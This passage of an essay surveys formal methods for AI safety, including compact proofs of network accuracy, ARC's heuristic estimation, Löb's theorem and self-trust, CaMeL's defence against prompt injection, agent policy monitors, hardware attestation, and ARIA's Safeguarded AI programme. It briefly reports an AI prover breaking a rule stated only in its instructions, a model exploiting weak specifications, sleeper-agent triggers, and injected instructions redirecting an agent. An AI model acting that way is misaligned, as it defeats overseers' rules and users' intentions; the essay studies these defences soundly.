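Labour was the larger obstacle, especially as a 2006 study had estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. AI has since greatly reduced the labour some proofs require, as the work on cryptographic libraries shows. But easier proofs wouldn't have fixed HACMS's bad model of deceleration, because correcting it required someone to measure the brakes.

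### How far this record applies to AI

Few verified systems are in operation, and they are not a random sample of verification projects. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) surveyed deployed verified systems and said that definitive answers about how practical verification is were beyond the scope of their survey. Such a survey excludes projects abandoned partway through the proof, so success probably looks more typical than it is.

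Much of the evidence also comes from the people who built or paid for the systems, but outsiders can inspect some of the proofs. seL4's proofs are public, and in late 2025 BlueRock released the specifications and proofs of NOVA, another small kernel that isolates programs from one another. Dougherty recalled NOVA in *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* as one of the few successes of large-scale industrial verification that outsiders had been able to see.

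Researchers also chose software that was suited to formal proof. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together, making design choices that simplify the proof. They also advise verifying only the parts on which security depends. Their first recommendation is hard to follow with a neural network, because its weights come from training.

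The code in these systems was mostly fixed, and its task was narrow. seL4 doesn't have to interpret a message to check whether one program may send it to another. A gatekeeper that only checks proof certificates or compares a DNA order with a list of permitted sequences would be similar, and the record of seL4 and CompCert is good reason to think engineers could make it very reliable. The nearest precedent in HACMS for a gatekeeper that also needs a world model is the model of the ground vehicle's brakes.

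## Other uses of formal methods in alignment research

Verification specialists have also worked on alignment problems that don't require a model of an AI system's surroundings. For instance, they can try to prove how accurate a network is on a fixed set of inputs, or require the system to give a proof with every answer. Checks on answers and commands mostly use established methods, but turning an explanation of a trained network into a proof has required new ones. One research group has concluded that researchers will need something weaker than proof for large networks.

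### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. They usually test an explanation by experiment, such as switching off the parts of the network that it treats as unimportant. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should shorten the proof, by showing which cases need no separate check, while keeping the proven minimum close to the true accuracy. These proofs are about average accuracy over all inputs, unlike robustness proofs, which cover small changes to one input.

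"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies a very small transformer trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Across 151 copies trained from different random starting weights, the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks all use roughly the same method. Their attention mechanism, which sets how much each input counts, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. The network then copies the weighted mixture to its output. In the list 50, 47, 47, 47, the 50 gets 93% of the weight. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, it gets only 53%, which is still enough for the right answer unless small stray signals from the rest of the network change the result.

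Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never returns a value above the network's true accuracy, whatever the network's weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. A much shorter one relies on how attention mixes its inputs. Suppose the list is 50, 12, 30, 7. If the network is right on every list made from 50, 12 and 7 that ends in 7, and on every such list made from 50, 30 and 7, then it must also be right on the original. So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers, and the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64) instead of its fourth power. To shorten the proof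 further, the researchers had to use everything they had worked out about the network.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Full explanation of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
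| A cruder approximation of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick shows how a fact about the network can improve a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on a number y. The first part is 0 when y is small and 10 when y is large. The second is 10 when y is small and 0 when y is large, give or take 1. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, although no value of y makes both parts small. If the prover first moves the second part's average into the first part, the first part is always 10 and only the variation of 1 remains in the second, so the bound rises to 9. The trick works only if the second part depends mostly on y, which the researchers had to learn by studying the network.

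Gross and colleagues measured how much an explanation leaves open by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour. The proof that runs the network on every list leaves about a billion, one for each possible output on each list. The proof based on three different numbers leaves about 16,000, and the shortest proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. They also found that proofs of the same length gave better bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it.

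### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but someone who can't prove that the signs are random has to allow for a sum of 100. This problem arose even in the one-layer network that picks the largest number. Its attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation to the product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

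Later work applied the method to harder cases. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learn to combine operations such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks, but their explanations left out much of the internal structure. The paper's fuller explanation gave good bounds for a large share of the networks. When the proof failed, it was often because the network did not work as the explanation described. This is probably the best use of compact proofs so far, because the failed proofs exposed a false generalisation that a few well-chosen examples could have hidden.

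People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes activity in several layers of a model using one shared list of "features", many of which people can interpret. The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. The error after each layer is at most the previous error multiplied by the layer's largest possible amplification, plus any new error from the crosscoder's description. If every layer can double the existing error and adds 0.01 of new error, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from a single layer.

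For a small language model with 33 million parameters, the recipe gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. The error terms were more useful. One measures how much features interfere with each other at a neuron, and the researchers trained new crosscoders to keep it small. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the new crosscoders retained about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for ordinary ones. Early results also suggest that features interact noticeably in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a hidden trigger.

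Compact proofs needed new methods because ordinary verifiers use only a network's architecture and weights, not an explanation of what it has learned. Compact proofs are also far from a safety guarantee. The theorem can bound any score a program can calculate, so it could in principle cover harmful outputs, but someone would have to define harm and choose the inputs. A proven accuracy of 95.3% still allows failures on up to 4.7% of inputs, which is far too many if a failure could be catastrophic.

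### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, funded the work by Gross and colleagues and drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to rule out every way the parts of a network might interact, including coincidences that almost certainly don't happen, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians have no reason to doubt it.

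ARC instead assumes that there is no structure until someone points it out. Suppose two features in a network are each active on 10% of inputs. The default estimate is that both are active at once on 1%. If someone notices that both respond to the same word, the estimate rises towards 10%. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposed studying this kind of reasoning mathematically and noted that no formal framework for it existed. ARC applied this reasoning to the network that finds the largest of several numbers, and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

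Heuristic estimates lack the soundness of proofs, which stay correct if they were correct to begin with, so learning more about the network can change an estimate completely. This matters for safety because the default assumption ignores structure such as a hidden trigger. The method therefore depends on a thorough search for structure. ARC hopes to build the explanation while the network trains, so that it would include a trigger as the trigger formed.

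A researcher also needs a way to tell when the search has gone far enough. ARC suggests counting "surprise" in bits, where a fair coin landing heads counts as one bit. In its example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, that is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other half. Describing the pattern of gates that causes this takes 23 bits and leaves nothing to explain. ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding a negated copy of it, so there should be no further structure to find.

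### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The main reason is that sampling estimates the probability of rare disasters poorly. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case, but someone who knows about the three conditions can measure each chance separately and multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸.

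The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs, a pollster would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs but not change its estimate for any other input without a structural reason. An algorithm would use the explanations, which could be as large as the network itself, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand them. This differs substantially from the work by Gross and colleagues, which started from a human explanation.

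In 2026, ARC reached its goal for one class of networks, simple layered networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gives the algorithms and proofs. The algorithms track an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For a given accuracy, their computing time grows in proportion to the width of the layers, while the time for sampling grows with the width squared. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, but they often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had tuned the code for the hardware.

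The algorithm did even better on rare events, where it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30% using the same computation as a million sampling runs. In an earlier ARC project, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods with access to a network's internals also beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformers.

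However, a network with random weights has not learned anything. Training creates structure that the new algorithm doesn't track, and extending the algorithm to trained networks remains an open problem. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand a trained network with 32 parameters, but they have not managed this for one with 432. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director puts at less than even odds.

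### Trusting a successor

Ramana Kumar's 2015 project concerned an AI system that hands over to a successor with the same rules of proof. Before it does so, the system has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true.

Löb's theorem rules this out as a general policy. A proof system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then X is true." *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the theorem to AI systems that verify themselves.

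1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this proves X.
2. The system can follow that reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then X is provable".
3. Suppose it also proves "if X is provable, then X is true". It can then combine the two statements to get "if L is provable, then X is true".
4. This last statement is L, so the system has now proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and X follows.

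X can be any claim, so a system that trusted all its own proofs could "prove" that every action was safe. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which X is a contradiction.

The first system can avoid this problem by using stronger axioms than its successor. In 2015 Kumar and Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, implemented this in the proof assistant HOL4. They assumed the existence of an enormous set that ordinary set theory cannot prove exists. With that set they built a mathematical model of HOL4's logic inside the logic itself, and showed that a statement provable in the logic is true in the model. The user can then conclude that the statement holds. They also extended the method to systems that replace themselves, which required assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

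If each system simply has weaker axioms than the one before, ten levels of axioms allow only nine replacements. The infinite hierarchy was meant to avoid this. Kumar and Fallenstein used existing logic and an existing proof assistant, but had to build the link between a logic and its own model.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, found the same obstacle outside proof assistants, in the standard logics that philosophers use for knowledge and belief. In the usual logic of belief, for example, an ideal agent believes that all its beliefs are true, which causes the problem when combined with self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach proposed two sets of axioms that avoid it.

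This work matters only in a fairly narrow situation, when someone has to approve all of a successor's future reasoning at once. If the first system, or a fixed proof checker, examines each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, nobody needs a general theorem about trust, because a checked proof of X already establishes X. Current language models don't choose their actions by formal proof, so for now the result is more of a warning about self-approval than a tool for developers.

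### Models that prove their answers

A fixed checker can also give users a much simpler reason to trust a model's answer. If a model scores 90% on algebra tests, a user can't tell from that score whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is right. The approach comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s. In these, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover.

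The verifier must be complete, meaning that an ideal prover can always get it to accept a correct answer. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can get it to accept a wrong answer with probability greater than some small s. Soundness holds for every question and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. If the verifier accepts a model's answers on 96% of questions and s is 1%, at least 95% of the model's answers must be correct. More importantly, the user can run the verifier on a single answer.

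Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. Suppose a network claims that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. Its proof is a pair of whole numbers, −1 and 1, for which

(−1) × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6.

The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 12 and 18 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the network had output 3, no proof would have existed, because every such combination of 12 and 18 is a multiple of 6. In this case s is zero.

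An ordinary network with 6.3 million parameters found the right divisor 99.8% of the time for numbers up to 10,000. When Amit and colleagues trained it on examples with proofs, it gave an acceptable proof for 60.3% of questions. Rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted a proof raised this to 78.3%, though this stage was slow, taking about four million rounds. Showing it intermediate steps of the calculation brought the figure to 96%. The network could also prove answers that needed more steps than it had seen in training, so it had not just memorised the procedure.

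The definition of a sound verifier is old, so Amit and colleagues mainly had to invent ways to train the prover. Their method applies to a very wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But the question must have a precisely defined answer and someone has to write the verifier, which rules out questions such as whether a piece of medical advice will hurt a patient. Each task also needs its own trained model.

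Other researchers have tried using trained models or people as verifiers, instead of writing the verifier by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses trained verifiers, which can handle less formal tasks but lack a hand-proved guarantee of soundness. It notes that compact proofs offer stronger guarantees because they use the model's internals, but do not yet scale to the same problems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a person as the verifier. The classical theory of interactive proofs doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, and people make mistakes.

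### Checked reasoning and code that carries a proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a language model's mathematical reasoning. The model writes its solution in ordinary language, a second process translates each step into Lean, and a prover tries to prove it. Suppose a problem asks for the price of three £4 pens with 25% off. Lean can confirm that 3 × 4 = 12 and that three quarters of 12 is 9, and it would reject a step that gave 8. But if the discount applied only to the third pen, the correct answer would be £11, and every step in the £9 solution would still pass. A correct step can also fail because it was translated poorly or the prover can't find a proof, so a failed check is weaker evidence than a successful one.

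Generated code can come with a proof in the same way. This technique, called proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s and is the basis for the chips that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. A user could refuse to run an AI-written script unless it came with a proof that it deletes files only inside one folder.

This is easier than vericoding in one important respect, because experts can write the rule about deleting files once, examine it carefully, and use it for every script. Vericoding needs a new specification for each program, because the specification describes everything that program should do.

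Even so, the rule can be wrong. Suppose it requires each file's address to begin with "/project/". The address "/project/../payroll" passes, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the script could delete the payroll. A shortcut inside the project folder could also lead somewhere else. A better rule would refer to the file that the operating system opens, but the proof would then depend on a model of the file system. The operating system can also enforce the folder limit directly by denying the script access to everything else, but this might stop a bad script halfway through its work, whereas a proof catches it before it starts.

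### Formal policies for agents

An AI agent that uses tools can send emails, make payments and run commands, often in an order that nobody planned. Developers can write a formal policy for these actions and have separate software enforce it. Many useful policies depend on what happened earlier. For example, a company might forbid an agent that has read a confidential file from emailing anyone outside the company. The software needs only two states, "has not read" and "has read", and blocks outside emails in the second. Engineers have used monitors like this for decades, and they work the same way regardless of the language model's size.

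The AI system that wrote proofs for curve25519-dalek shows why it helps to enforce rules with software. It followed the rule that software enforced but broke the rule against new axioms, which at first appeared only in its instructions.

The two-state policy also blocks a harmless email about lunch. A more precise policy tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, does this to defend agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records the source of every value, and checks the policy before each action.

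Suppose the user asks the agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a new step, such as deleting files, because the program was complete before anything read the notes. The attacker could still replace Bob's address, but the interpreter would record that the address came from the notes, and the policy could require the user to confirm it. On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with these protections, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

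Information-flow tracking of this kind is an established security technique, and the new part is the division of work between the two language models. The guarantee covers actions and the data they use but not the content of the text, so an attacker could still make the agent give a false summary of the notes. Somebody also has to write the policies, and users who have to confirm too many actions may stop reading the requests. A monitor can block forbidden actions, but it can't make an agent take necessary ones, such as warning a customer about a dangerous product.

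### Hardware that reports how it is used

A software policy doesn't work if the computer's owner switches it off. Hardware attestation, the signed fingerprint that Ammann proposed for DNA synthesisers, lets someone check remotely what a machine is running. An inspector sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprint, so that the owner can't replay an old report. The manufacturer's records show that the signing key belongs to a real chip.

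The same method could help enforce rules about AI development. If a company agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, signed counters on its chips could show whether it had used that much computation. Reaching the limit would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The counters could not show what the computation was for, since a chip does similar arithmetic when it trains a model and when it answers questions. To address this, the company could regularly save copies of the model during training, along with the data it used in between. An inspector could then rerun randomly chosen stages of the training and compare the results. If the company had falsified 1% of the stages, checking 300 would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. The inspector would also have to allow for tiny differences in rounding between machines.

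Basic attestation carries over from ordinary computer security with little change, but reporting on a whole training run needs new protocols. Formal verification can help with the small programs inside the chip that hold the key and sign the reports, which resemble the narrow, fixed code that engineers have verified before. It can't show that nobody has opened the chip and extracted the key, or that the company has no undeclared chips. Even a perfect report shows only which program ran and how much, so somebody still has to decide whether that program is safe.

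## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme as a test case

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt so far to build the kind of system that guaranteed safe AI calls for. ARIA budgeted £59 million for it, more than ten times as much as the Future of Life Institute's whole 2015 grants round. Dalrymple published his plan in February 2024, five months before ARIA was due to choose the first teams, so readers can compare what he expected with what happened.

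### The 2024 plan

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. In the first, mathematicians and programmers would build languages for writing world models and specifications, along with software for checking proof certificates. In the second, a machine-learning team would develop AI systems that could use these tools. In the third, companies and researchers would apply the result to jobs such as running an energy network or planning a clinical trial. Each controller would operate behind a gatekeeper that checked its safety proof.

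ARIA wanted the programme to end with a scalable proof of concept in one domain, and The Next Web (2024) mentioned grid balancing and supply chains as candidates. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said a successful demonstration would "materially change how we think about AI safety".

Dalrymple also hoped that the demonstration would help persuade countries to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The plan could therefore succeed only if the modelling and proofs worked on a real system and dangerous AI did not become widely available before countries reached such an agreement.

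Some readers also liked the plan because it proposed a different kind of AI. The forum post *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* called it the most credible alternative to scaled-up transformers, which the post's author considered too flawed to be safe.

### Who received the money

ARIA funded 22 theory projects and asked the researchers to jointly produce one dissertation-length definition of the new languages. A common language would be useful for a system such as a power station. The station's control software moves between discrete states, the current varies continuously, demand is partly random, and a neural network might choose the settings. Engineers have a separate modelling language for each of these, but a proof about the whole station has to combine them.

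About nine of the 22 projects have titles that refer to category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures fit together, or to the diagrams it uses. Other projects are closer to ordinary verification. Abate, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper, leads a project on certifying AI agents, and Giacobbe leads one on the supermartingale certificates used for systems that depend on chance.

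The first call for this work offered £3.5 million, according to ARIA (2024). The University of Oxford reported £682,000 for its project on categorical probability. If ARIA kept to the advertised total, the other 21 projects received an average of about £134,000 each, which pays for one or two researchers for a limited time.

A larger call, for £14.2 million, covered the software that would store and check the models, along with its user interfaces. Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertised the call, said that three to six teams were expected in total and that a decision on whether each project should continue would follow after a year. ARIA also sought economists, lawyers and political scientists to work on questions such as who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

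After publishing the plan, ARIA concluded from public feedback that it needed to understand the application areas early. It funded nine application teams across the UK, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). These were preliminary projects, and a second phase was supposed to follow.

### What the teams have produced

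The 2024 work on neural certificates by Giacobbe and colleagues is still the clearest numerical result, but it concerned circuits rather than the physical systems the applications were meant to cover.

Two executives of the start-up HASH lead SAILS, one of the application teams, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners. Interviews are a sensible way to find out what a specification should contain, but ARIA gives no figures for how accurate the models are or how much money or medicine they have saved.

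The theorists have also published some results. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the projects, wrote a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions, the certificates that show a system settles at a goal. This could help with large systems such as power grids, where engineers might prove things about each generator separately and then combine the proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least 11 of the 22 theory projects were still active in September 2026 and at least seven had closed. One closed project was called "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", which sounds close to the joint result ARIA had asked for. Closed projects may simply have reached the end of their grants.

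By early December 2026, ARIA's programme page listed no working gatekeeper and no certified controller in a physical domain. The original plan didn't promise either by then, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. But ARIA had already dropped the two parts of the plan that were most likely to produce one.

### The cancelled machine-learning team

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the AI for the gatekeeper workflow. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, close to the deadline.

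Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, he said, "every frontier model has more capability than I expected at that point in time". Measurements by the evaluator METR had exceeded his expectations too. He now expected many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop to appear soon in general-purpose models anyway.

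The cancellation was quick. Dalrymple mentioned to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that was possible, but he agreed, and so did Gur.

His forecast about proofs has held up well, since a general-purpose model wrote the proofs for curve25519-dalek nine months later. Spending £18 million on a team to build something similar would have been hard to justify. But the workflow also needed AI that could help write accurate models of physical systems, and there has been no comparable breakthrough there. The change also left the programme dependent on transformers, although the forum post had expressed the hope that the programme would replace them.

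ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It had meant them mainly for controllers of physical systems, but now wanted them to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems increasingly send signals over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires.

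He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the open-source tools. A proof has to cover every case, so a model would find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a handful of tests. It could still exploit weak specifications, as Tan's small model did. Better provers would make the toolkit more useful, but someone would have to write good exercises first.

### The cancelled physical applications

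Early in 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of funding for physical applications. The nine existing teams could finish their projects, and a few that had made exceptional progress might get extensions. New application work would focus on cybersecurity.

ARIA explained that it had wanted to demonstrate a way of offering AI that would be much safer than a general-purpose chat service, but that progress had since been fast enough to falsify "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

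A grid operator that uses a very capable AI system only through a gatekeeper is protected from mistakes or sabotage by that system, but the gatekeeper doesn't restrict an attacker who can use a similar system without one. While such systems are scarce, a convincing demonstration could help persuade governments to keep them behind gatekeepers, but once they are widely available, it mostly helps the grid operator.

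ARIA's stated reasons concerned the speed of AI progress and who would have access to it. ARIA didn't report that anyone had tried to model a grid and failed. Dickson had predicted that AI help with modelling would arrive after dangerous systems did, and so far the timing has been roughly as he feared. His other claim, that the modelling is too hard even with help, went untested because ARIA cancelled the larger projects before they started.

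Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director soon afterwards, and he became a technical adviser. Kathleen Fisher had by then succeeded Gur as chief executive. It would be easy to read too much into these changes. ARIA normally appoints programme directors for three years, with a possible extension of two, and Dalrymple had served almost three. Ammann had worked on the programme from the start and took part in the decision to cancel the machine-learning competition. (ARIA's page still listed her as director in mid-October 2026. By early December the team list left her out, with no reason given, although the text below it still described her as taking over the role.)

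### The revised thesis of May 2026

Ammann gave the programme a new goal in the revised thesis, "societal resilience", because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In practice, this goal means making software and infrastructure harder for attackers to break, whether or not the attackers use AI.

Most of the document is about tools for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. Today's proof assistants store proofs as text files written for people. Ammann wants something closer to a database that accepts a new theorem only if its proof passes the checker. If one agent proved that a controller never opens two valves at once, other agents could build on that result immediately. If someone later changed the controller, the software would recheck only what depended on it. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the idea behind SQL databases.

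The languages are supposed to handle continuous as well as discrete systems, chance as well as nondeterminism, and neural networks as components. This is much the same mathematics as in the original plan, and most of it would be unnecessary for a programme that only verified ordinary software.

If AI agents write most of the proofs, people will mainly have to look for mistakes in specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds interfaces that help them do this, for example by showing edge cases that a specification permits. Other teams work on making certificates portable, so that a regulator could check, without seeing trade secrets, that a company's proof applies to the product on sale.

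Ammann acknowledges that much remains uncertain, including how much AI agents can help if they are not fully reliable and whether the most capable models will stay "reasonably steerable" through 2030.

### Eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA opened its £20 million cybersecurity funding call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" to build and verify important software, and one independent "Red Team" to attack it. Each Blue Team would typically have two to four people and could spend around £200,000 on computing every eight weeks.

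The work runs in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it for one week with full access to the development process, and the eighth week is for discussing the results and the next target. HACMS relied on the same kind of test. Repeated attacks should also expose weak specifications.

In the end ARIA funded eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The containment work keeps a little of the gatekeeper idea, but keeping an AI agent inside its part of a computer is much simpler than judging whether its instructions to a power station are safe. ARIA still accepts project proposals and reviews them every quarter.

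If the first teams started on 1 September as planned, they would have completed one full cycle by early December 2026. The Red Team could have attacked each system only once by then, and ARIA had not published any results. The planned end date of November 2027 leaves time for about eight cycles.

Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, explains the urgency. AI systems that find bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install each fix, often on old equipment that can't easily be switched off. A proof could rule out a whole class of bugs in advance. She mentions a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

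The zlib theorem can be stated in one sentence, which is part of why software is an attractive place to start. But it isn't a complete specification, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Ammann acknowledges the general problem and says that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

### A retreat to software or a first step

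One interpretation is that ARIA retreated to the settings where formal verification already worked. Its argument for cybersecurity supports this. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by "sending bits through wires", and says the attack surface is bounded and can in principle be fully characterised. Pure cyber, like device drivers but unlike city streets, therefore has a clear boundary between system and environment.

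The environment is also easier to over-approximate. A firewall's designers can assume an attacker may send any sequence of bits, because the firewall can reject most of them with little downside. ARIA's choice therefore avoids the main difficulty critics had raised about world models.

The definition excludes tricking employees and exploiting misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave the other 60–70%. Attackers who could no longer exploit bugs would presumably put more effort into the excluded methods.

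The other interpretation is that ARIA put the quickest benefit first. Dalrymple said that feedback comes much faster in information technology and that the programme needed to make a difference sooner. A team can attack a firewall every eight weeks, while a grid operator might wait years for a storm that exposes a bad assumption. Ammann still lists energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems as later applications, and still describes the design as having a main controller, a runtime monitor and a certified backup.

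Cybersecurity also requires some modelling. ARIA wants proofs to extend from source code down to the processor, whose behaviour manufacturers usually describe in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Turning that prose into mathematics is a world-modelling problem, though an unusually favourable one, since people designed the processor and can test it as often as they like.

These interpretations overlap more than they first appear to. Feedback is slow for physical systems because someone has to observe the world, which is also why critics expected world models to be difficult. Choosing software for its fast feedback therefore concedes part of their argument. In the revised thesis, Ammann says that verification for climate, ecology and economics may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is also a partial concession, because a consistent climate model can still be wrong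 about the climate.

The case is weaker evidence about whether a physical gatekeeper is possible. ARIA cancelled the projects that might have built one, so there is no failed attempt to study, and no similar programme exists elsewhere for comparison. ARIA also encourages its directors to cut and redirect work, so a cancellation there is weaker evidence of failure than one at a more cautious funder. Nearly all the explanations come from ARIA itself. The case is more informative about timing, because a funder that believed in the idea, had £59 million and could choose its own targets decided within two years that the original route to influence was too slow.

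Money and time make a large physical demonstration unlikely before the programme ends. The advertised £3.5 million for theory and £14.2 million for infrastructure and interfaces, the £18 million moved to tools and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £57.7 million. That is almost the whole budget, and it excludes the nine application teams and the social scientists. Some calls may have cost less than advertised, but a major project on a grid would probably still need new funding.

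Ammann has left open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity call took about three and a half months from its opening to the planned start of work. At that speed, teams chosen through a call opening in January would start in mid-April and have a little over eight months left. That might be enough time to certify a planning tool for a supply chain that SAILS has already modelled. It seems far too little to model a national grid, verify a controller for it and persuade an operator to switch it on. "Retreat" is therefore the better description of the demonstrations for the life of the programme, though the theory and tools could still support a return to physical systems.
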